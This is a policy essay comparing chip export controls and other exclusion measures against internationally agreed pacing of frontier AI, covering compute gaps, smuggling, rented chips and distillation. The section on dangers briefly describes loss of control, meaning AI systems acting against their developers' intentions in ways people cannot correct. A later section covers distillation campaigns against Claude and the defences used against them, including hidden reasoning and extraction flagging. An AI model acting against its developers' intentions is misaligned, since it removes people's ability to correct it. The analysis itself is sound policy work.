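# Excluding Rivals or Slowing Down Together: Two Policies for Frontier AI and Their Long-Term Trade-offs

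## Two policies: keeping rivals back and slowing down together

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write software, carry out research and operate computers. A handful of companies build them. Most of the leaders are in the United States, and most of the close followers are in China. Governments fear that a rival will get the most powerful systems first, and some also fear that nobody will be able to control them. Two broad policies address these fears. A government can try to keep its rivals from building frontier AI, or it can agree with them that everyone will slow down.

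Both policies work largely through compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a leading and a following country, in which a developer divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. A country without enough chips falls behind, and a country that slows down can move some of its chips from capability research to safety research. Knowledge also matters, because a follower that learns the leader's methods needs to do less research of its own.

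AI progress in late 2026 is fast, and AI now does part of the development work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that the "time horizon" of AI models on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At that rate, a developer six months behind has models that manage tasks about a third as long as the leader's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished, unaided, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If that continues, it leads towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors.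 Outsiders can see only some of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

### Why a lead matters

A lead is the number of months since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. The value of a six-month lead depends on what a government hopes to do with it, and governments have not settled this. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes competing ideas of victory. On the military view, advanced AI is a weapon that a country should get early and guard closely. On the economic view, it resembles oil, and the winner is whoever sells it to the world, so tight controls look self-defeating. On a hybrid view, access to AI is a bargaining chip for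 winning allies.

The military hopes and fears centre on nuclear deterrence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe other analysts' worries that a much stronger AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence, leaving a nuclear power unable to strike back. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and that others expect espionage to wipe out any advantage quickly. No one has tested these claims, but governments may act on the fear anyway.

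The economic question is whether an early lead reinforces itself. A model from RAND, the US research institute, covers two economies competing over human-level AI. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of the technology, how intensively firms use it, hardware and, in some versions, capital. If better AI leads to more use, and more use pays for more hardware, a temporary lead can become a lasting limit on what the rival can do. If those links are weak, the follower catches up and the leader's advantage lasts only a few years.

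### Four dangers, two time frames

The danger that sets AI apart from earlier arms races is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. An automated training process, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numerical weights that determine a frontier model's behaviour. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a given choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. They rank this danger above all the others because they think humanity could probably survive the rest. Readers who accept that ranking will not be much reassured if the right country wins the race.

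Misuse means people using AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons or similar ends. The AI does what its user asks, and the danger comes from the user's aims. This danger grows as more people get capable models, so it depends on how widely capability spreads as well as how fast the frontier moves.

War between rivals could start in several ways. Rendall and colleagues stress that military AI gives leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count planes or missiles. Two governments may therefore each believe they would win. A government that expects to fall behind permanently may also prefer to fight early.

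The final danger is a lasting concentration of power, which could arise even if AI works exactly as its makers intended, because too few people control it. A government could use AI for surveillance, propaganda and policing on a scale that makes opposition hopeless, or one country could come to dominate the others. A single person or company could also gain too much power. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, names this as one of two major risks, along with loss of control.

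These dangers differ in timing. Short-term risk runs until the end of the takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Long-term risk covers the decades after that. The risks of losing control and of war may be greatest during takeoff, when capabilities change fastest, while a concentration of power that begins in those months could do most of its harm later.

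The boundary between the two is a level of capability, so it has no fixed date. In Gan's illustrative scenario, which uses figures from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, and the second half of the rise in capability takes only the last three. A slowdown means AI reaches the boundary later. People then live with each level of AI for longer, but they know more about safety when they reach it. Whether this lowers the total risk depends on which effect is larger.

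### The two policies and the ground between them

Strategic exclusion is any policy that keeps rival states or firms from getting the chips and knowledge needed to build frontier AI. Other writers call it denial, export control or containment, and all of these terms cover a range of measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists export controls and licences for graphics processors (the chips that do most AI work), large computing clusters and the weights of frontier models, along with limits on what Americans may do to support AI development in certain countries. Exclusion policies also differ in their aims. An analysis from the Asia Society traces current American policy to speeches in 2022 by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who wanted as large a lead over China as possible in certain technologies and rejected a "sliding scale", under which the United States would only need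 to stay a set distance ahead.

Global pacing means slowing or pausing the growth of AI capabilities by agreement among the leading powers, with checks on compliance. It also covers a range of policies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory paper about two competing firms, models development speed on a scale from zero (a pause) to one (an all-out race), and real proposals fall at very different points on that scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for slower gains in capability and expects that progress will still seem fast. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for less than either. They want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing,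 so that the option exists.

Unilateral pacing, in which one country slows its own developers while its rivals stay free to continue, lies between the two policies. Like global pacing, it slows AI down, and like exclusion, it doesn't need the rival's consent. Its weakness is that rivals can catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. *Who Can Say No? (2026)* argues similarly that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and leave the world no safer. The catch-up time, meaning the months a follower would need to reach a leader that stopped today, can be longer than the lead itself, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. The follower would still catch up eventually.

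### A six-month lead, worked through

Take two countries, A and B, with A six months ahead. Each climbs one step of capability a month, so A stands on step 6 when B stands on step 0. Suppose that any policy, where it applies, cuts a country's speed by half. A year later the positions are these:

| Policy | A's step | B's step | Distance | Months from the start until A reaches step 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
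| None | 18 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Strategic exclusion (B at half speed) | 18 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Global pacing (both at half speed) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Unilateral pacing (A at half speed) | 12 | 12 | 0 | 36 |

Exclusion doubles A's lead over B from six steps to twelve, but A still reaches step 24 when it would have anyway. Global pacing slows both countries, so A's lead stays at six steps and everyone has 18 more months to prepare for whatever step 24 brings. Unilateral pacing delays A by the same amount, but A loses its lead within the year and B reaches step 24 first.

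Exclusion can also gain time, but only if A chooses to use it. If A stops at the end of the year and the controls stay in place, B needs 24 months to cover the twelve steps between them. Without the controls, B would have been only six steps behind and could have caught up in six months.

The example also shows why a lead measured in months can mislead. Under global pacing, B is on step 6 after a year, and A was there twelve months earlier, so by the definition A's lead has doubled. But A is still the same number of steps ahead, and each step now takes longer. Comparing leads across policies therefore makes sense only if we also consider how fast each side is moving.

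Real progress is less even than one step a month. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind at the start of takeoff trails by about 6% of the total progress made during takeoff. If it were still six months behind when the leader finished, it would have made less than half of that progress. The same lead in months is a much larger gap late in takeoff than early, which gives the leader a reason to keep its lead and the follower a reason to worry.

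### The tension between them

One argument for keeping rivals back is that a lead gives a country room to slow down at home. A country twelve steps ahead can stop for a few months to test a model, which would put it behind if it were level with its rival. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* recounts that for this reason Amodei, who wants slower progress, also backs restrictions on advanced chips going to China and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

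The chip controls hurt B immediately, but B has only A's word that they will lead to more caution. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one country's effort to protect itself provokes a response that leaves both worse off. B has good reason to spend more on its own chips, steal what it cannot buy and cut its safety testing short. Rendall and colleagues expect this kind of race to the bottom on safety, and add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, pushing hard to stay ahead of China could provoke it to start racing.

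A may also never use its lead to slow down. Kumari reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this, or that wants the largest lead it can get, will never think its lead is large enough to start slowing down. The argument that exclusion provides time therefore also depends on a government being willing to slow down while it is still ahead, and on others having some way to tell that it has.

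Global pacing eases the dilemma because neither side slows down while its rival continues, but each must accept checks by the other and the risk that the other will advance in secret. The effect on the lead depends on the terms. In Gan's model, the capability gap stays the same while both countries pause. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead and that the inspections could leak sensitive information.

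## Denying rivals advanced chips

Chips are the easiest part of frontier AI to keep from a rival because they have to pass through a few highly specialised factories before anyone can use them, whereas a single person can take an idea out of a company. Most of those factories are in the United States or friendly countries, so the US government can often stop a sale even when the seller isn't American.

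### From design to data centre

Nvidia, an American company, leads in designing AI chips, and Huawei is its main Chinese rival. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025), Huawei's chips were almost as good as Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, but depended on silicon wafers from a Taiwanese manufacturer.

A lithography machine prints the design onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019. China can make decent chips with older machines, but not the best ones.

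Foundries are the factories that run these machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of Nvidia's chips. AI Futures Project found that SMIC, TSMC's Chinese counterpart, gets fewer working chips from each wafer and that those chips perform worse.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Without enough of it, the processor sits idle much of the time. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory. The rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes.

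The finished chips go into data centres, which link thousands of them together. Frontier training needs large clusters, so *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, leaves out clusters of 2,000 chips or fewer when it estimates what Chinese companies can train on. Companies can also rent chips in data centres instead of buying them, so a company in Beijing can use chips in Malaysia that it couldn't legally import.

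The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, enforces it. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records that in June the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei without a licence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique from 2025, argues that the controls forced two American allies, Japan and the Netherlands, into the dispute.

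### Four years of changing rules

The present controls began on 7 October 2022. According to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), they covered advanced chips and computers containing them. They also covered some chipmaking equipment because, as BIS later put it, the aim was to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.

The first version relied on a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia altered its chips slightly and sold China the A800 and H800. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, says these chips made possible the rise of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models startled investors in early 2025. BIS closed the gap after a year. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the October 2023 rules instead used performance density, which is computing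 performance relative to chip size. The rules also extended licensing to 43 countries, to make it harder for middlemen to resell chips to China.

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the rules as intended to delay China's advanced AI and hamper its domestic chip industry.

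The Biden administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was much broader. It required a licence to export the most advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes its three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies could buy freely, 23 countries under arms embargoes (including China) could expect refusal, and everyone else faced limits on quantity. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

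The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. In August BIS ended an exemption that had let some foreign companies ship American equipment to their Chinese factories without a licence. It said it would license what those factories needed to keep running, but nothing to expand or upgrade them. In September it extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by a listed company. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* recounts that BIS suspended this measure after talks with President Xi, in which China agreed to suspend new limits on rare-earth exports. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026.

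The largest reversal came in January 2026, when BIS began to review licence applications for the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, case by case instead of presuming that it would deny them. The seller must show that the sale won't reduce supply to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the product. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that Nvidia may sell both the H20 and the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, remain off limits.

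The number of chips licensed for export can differ from the number delivered. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports, citing records released by a House committee, that the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying the H200, and Nvidia has since said it no longer sells the chip to China.

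#### The rule on rented chips

By 2026 the biggest gap in the export controls was that Chinese companies could rent advanced chips located abroad. The 2023 rules barred exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rules did not specify whether this included chips that stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese company used them over the internet. Data centres multiplied in South-East Asia to meet the demand for rented chips.

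BIS answered with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone supplying chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, which ChinaTalk equates to about 760 H100s. The rule also applies to chips already in place if their owner starts renting them to such a company. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although ChinaTalk notes an exemption for buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments.

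The rule is in force, but much about it is unsettled. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February to get permission, and that BIS will judge each request individually. The rule's legal basis is also in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power, and that it had lobbied Congress for the authority to regulate it. The House has passed a bill granting that authority, the Remote Access Security Act, but the Senate has not.

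Congress may soon go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor stocks of them.
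- The Match Act would have the US negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then apply its own controls to foreign companies.

None of the three is law yet. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the White House had worked with lawmakers on the texts but had not endorsed them. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from that year's defense bill.

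The export rules on chips have changed nearly every year, and the same administration has both loosened and tightened them. This matters for any plan that depends on lasting exclusion, because American officials who hope to use any lead the rules create can't assume that today's rules will hold, and nor can Chinese companies deciding whether to invest in domestic chips.

### How large the compute gap is

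The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading US labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones. ChinaTalk notes that this figure includes chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP calculates that a gap this size should put the US about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The actual lead in models is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

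Other ratios measure different things. 80,000 Hours compares production and says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese labs have more computing power than that ratio suggests because they also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American labs' advantage at roughly 10 to 100 times.

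There is no official count of China's chips, so analysts estimate the total. They convert each type into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak operations per second with an H100's. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rentals, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion piece, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, instead estimated that China's chatbots, recommendation systems, training runs and other workloads would need a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming that only 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment, it also arrived at a total of 2.8 million.

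The agreement between the two is less reassuring than it looks, because the second piece treats anything from 10% to 30% as a plausible share of chips in use, and that range alone would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. IFP's later figure of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for 2026 falls inside that range. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report on IFP's work, gives that figure and a forecast of 8.8 million for 2027, with American designs making up about 65% of the total.

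The controls caused only part of this gap. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs suffer from limited capital as well as from export controls. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and a company with that little revenue would buy fewer chips even without the controls. Still, the number of chips that Chinese companies try to buy suggests that the controls do limit their purchases. According to records that the House released in November, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-East Asia. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk estimates that those chips would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented supply.

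#### What a shortage does to a lab

A company that is short of chips may still be able to train one very good model. Heim compares compute to production lines. A company with few lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make many products or serve a large market. On this view, chip controls mainly limit how many experiments a lab can run and how many people can use its models. The controls also take effect slowly, because companies keep using the chips they already have.

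The clearest sign of an effect on the frontier itself comes from Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, which trains on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes an unnamed person who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing. The same person said capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall, and that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027.

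A doubling of Moonshot's release interval loosely resembles the two-country example, in which exclusion cut B's speed by half. However, each release might bring a bigger improvement if the company spends longer on it, and Moonshot is unusually exposed. Its estimate also assumes a complete cut-off, while BIS can still grant licences. Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, is already behind schedule with its next flagship, but stronger American defences against distillation caused part of that delay.

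### Where the controls leak

#### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled in 2024. It also cites IFP's assumption of 276,000 in 2026, calculated as 4% of planned American production. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smuggled chips supply around a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it.

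C4ADS, an American non-profit, found universities buying restricted chips through small Chinese contractors, which hid the chips in larger orders. It also found $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Shell companies handled the largest share of the trade. The biggest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and faces a criminal inquiry in the United States.

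Published model weights provide strong evidence that leading Chinese labs train on chips they can't legally import. A model's weights start out as random numbers whose exact values depend partly on the chip that generates them. Unemployment Labs, a research group led by a former OpenAI researcher, looked for traces of those starting values in published weights and then searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Financial Express reports that six models from four Chinese companies, all released since April 2026, matched Blackwell chips. The group also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it identified the right hardware every time. The method can't determine whether the labs smuggled the chips or rented them.

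Enforcement can make export controls more effective. Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict shipments to the country. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%.

#### Foreign clouds

In ChinaTalk's model, rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute in November 2026, but a third of what China can use to train the most advanced models, because rented clusters tend to be large. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Before the new rule, IFP expected the rented supply to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, which would have been more than two-fifths of the total increase in China's compute.

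About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI has traced to sites with likely Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, so inspectors could cover most of the known supply with a few visits. ChinaTalk estimates that for every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute falls a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half of it would therefore set China's compute back by five to six months. The delay in capabilities would probably be shorter, since Chinese labs can still learn from American models.

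An exemption could undo much of this. The rule doesn't apply to data centres that Chinese companies use only for commercial recommendation systems, such as software that picks the next video. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ByteDance has an obvious claim to the exemption, and it would be hard to check that chips meant for recommending videos are never used to train a language model. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, at least for now, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there.

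The rule shows early signs of having an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* notes reports of spare computing capacity in Asia since the rules tightened. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe. The rule also covers Europe, so renting there will help only if the company gets a licence, stays under the threshold or finds an operator willing to break the law.

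#### Stockpiles and efficiency

Controls that take months to draft give buyers time to prepare. Heim says that news of the December 2024 limits on memory leaked in July, and that Chinese companies then bought several years' supply. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, he adds that DeepSeek reportedly had 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips from before the controls. Companies can also buy chips that fall just below the limits. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards this year to run AI.

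The other response to scarcity is to do more with each chip. DeepSeek claimed to have trained one of its models for $6 million when American companies were spending tens of millions. Zhipu says that a new design lets its latest model, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. These gains are real, but they don't give China a lasting advantage, because American labs can adopt the same methods and apply them to many more chips. Labs with more compute can also run more experiments, so they should find more improvements. For this reason ChinaTalk rejects efficiency as the explanation for how China keeps up. Followers can also copy leaders' ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

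### Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry

Critics argue that denying China advanced chips will eventually help it make its own. Chinese companies that can't count on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, and their money pays for Huawei's next generation of chips. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) reports the argument that lost American sales could speed up other countries' efforts to build their own supply chains for advanced chips. As a possible precedent, American controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow. DeepSeek is also moving its code from Nvidia's programming tools to Huawei's, and a company that has done that work has less reason to return to Nvidia.

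Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the controls began. In 2026, when Washington offered the H200, Beijing told its companies to hold back from buying it to protect domestic chipmakers, although it later made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. This suggests that China isn't building its own chips only because it can't buy American ones.

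The reply is stronger on the government's motives than on those of companies. Chinese labs prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. Expansión cites a count of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips. Controls push these labs towards Huawei, which a subsidy alone might not do. So the critics are probably right that the controls increase demand for Chinese chips.

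ServerNews reports an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacle to Huawei's production, and BIS has restricted exports of that memory since 2024. Heim reports that Taiwan's TSMC unknowingly made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a processor, for Huawei's earlier chips after a front company ordered them. Together they provided as much computing power as about a million H100s. A count of Huawei chips can therefore overstate what China can make itself.

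Production data show that China's domestic chips are still far from replacing American ones, and that shortages are worst in the parts of the supply chain that the controls target. The data can't show what China would have built without controls. For the next year or two, the controls probably reduce China's compute by more than the extra demand for Huawei's chips adds. Over a decade that could change, because China would no longer depend on the companies that Washington can pressure if it could make its own lithography machines and memory.

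Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT training chip will be available in the first quarter, three quarters ahead of schedule. The Match Act could also affect the outcome, because the bill would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. China still accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year.

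## Denying rivals knowledge of how leading models are built

Judging by chips alone, Chinese labs should be about 13 months behind, but their models trail by roughly half that. Diffusion, the spread of capability from leader to follower, probably explains much of the difference. ChinaTalk compares it to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by following close behind another. Governments and companies can restrict diffusion, but knowledge is harder to control than chips because it doesn't have to pass through a few factories. A lab that shuts out its rivals usually also excludes some customers, scientists or recruits.

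### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer asks it many questions, records the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), notes that developers can target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask. Many companies legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports that OpenAI encouraged customers to distil its models in October 2024.

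Distillation has become more valuable because leading labs now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now spend more than half their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by training on the stronger model's outputs. In one experiment, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model raised the small model's score on a maths test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

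#### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, so Chinese labs go through resellers. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

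By September the numbers were more than ten times as large. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises Anthropic's accusations against seven labs. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning. It attributed 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It also accused Moonshot of secretly passing about 300,000 of its customers' queries to Claude and presenting the answers as its own model's.

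These figures come from a company that competes with the labs it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. But there is separate evidence that the practice is common. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, and company and government documents, which show Chinese companies and universities using American models to train smaller domestic ones, with Beijing's encouragement.

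Governments disagree about whether any of this is wrong. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. When American officials complained in July, their Chinese counterparts called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened sanctions. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a way to coordinate their defences, and that both houses of Congress are working on legislation.

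#### Countermeasures and their limits

Distillers benefit most from copying the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning, use software to flag attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers' programs send back. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Anthropic has also begun charging for requests that Claude refuses because it recognises them as distillation.

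Hindustan Times reports that these defences may cost Anthropic about 5–7% of its revenue. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for honest developers who use the model to work out why it made a mistake.

Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude, where some sellers also sell their users' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved substantially when trained on the reconstructions.

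Hiding a model's reasoning protects its coding ability less than any other skill. When Claude works on a developer's computer, the developer can see the files it edits and the commands it runs. A follower can test the resulting code, keep what works and train a model on it. Coding is also the skill a leader would most want to protect, because it matters most for automating AI research.

Cutting the data that distillers collect by 99% could reduce the capability they gain by much less than 99%. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still be about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in the DeepSeek experiment. However, matching a frontier model takes far more data than that, and exchanges without the model's reasoning are less useful for training.

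### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, whereas distillation produces only an imitation. The thief can run the model, remove its safeguards and read all its reasoning, but still needs chips to run it and can't fully learn from the weights how to train a successor.

Model weights are easy to carry. Thezvi's *On Kimi K3* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, within the range of plausible sizes for Anthropic's large models. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. 80,000 Hours reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They planned to train a model on rented chips there and fly home with it.

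Criminals already steal large amounts of data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used Claude to help with its attacks and took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Another attacker broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Both stole business and personal data rather than model weights, but AI companies also buy software from suppliers, and a state intelligence service would have more resources than either attacker.

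A lab can keep its weights on fewer machines, let fewer people copy them and limit how much data can leave its network. These measures slow down engineers who work with the weights every day, and they become harder to apply as a company serves its models from more data centres. They may still be worthwhile, because one theft can undo a long period of exclusion. In the two-country example, a year of chip controls left B twelve steps behind A. If B then stole A's best model, it would immediately have that model's capabilities.

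### Papers, suppliers and staff

Ideas spread without anyone stealing them. Epoch AI says this happens through gossip, researchers who change jobs, and engineers who reconstruct a method from public information. Sometimes a lab only needs to know that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs released their own. OpenAI could keep its method secret, but selling the product revealed that the method worked.

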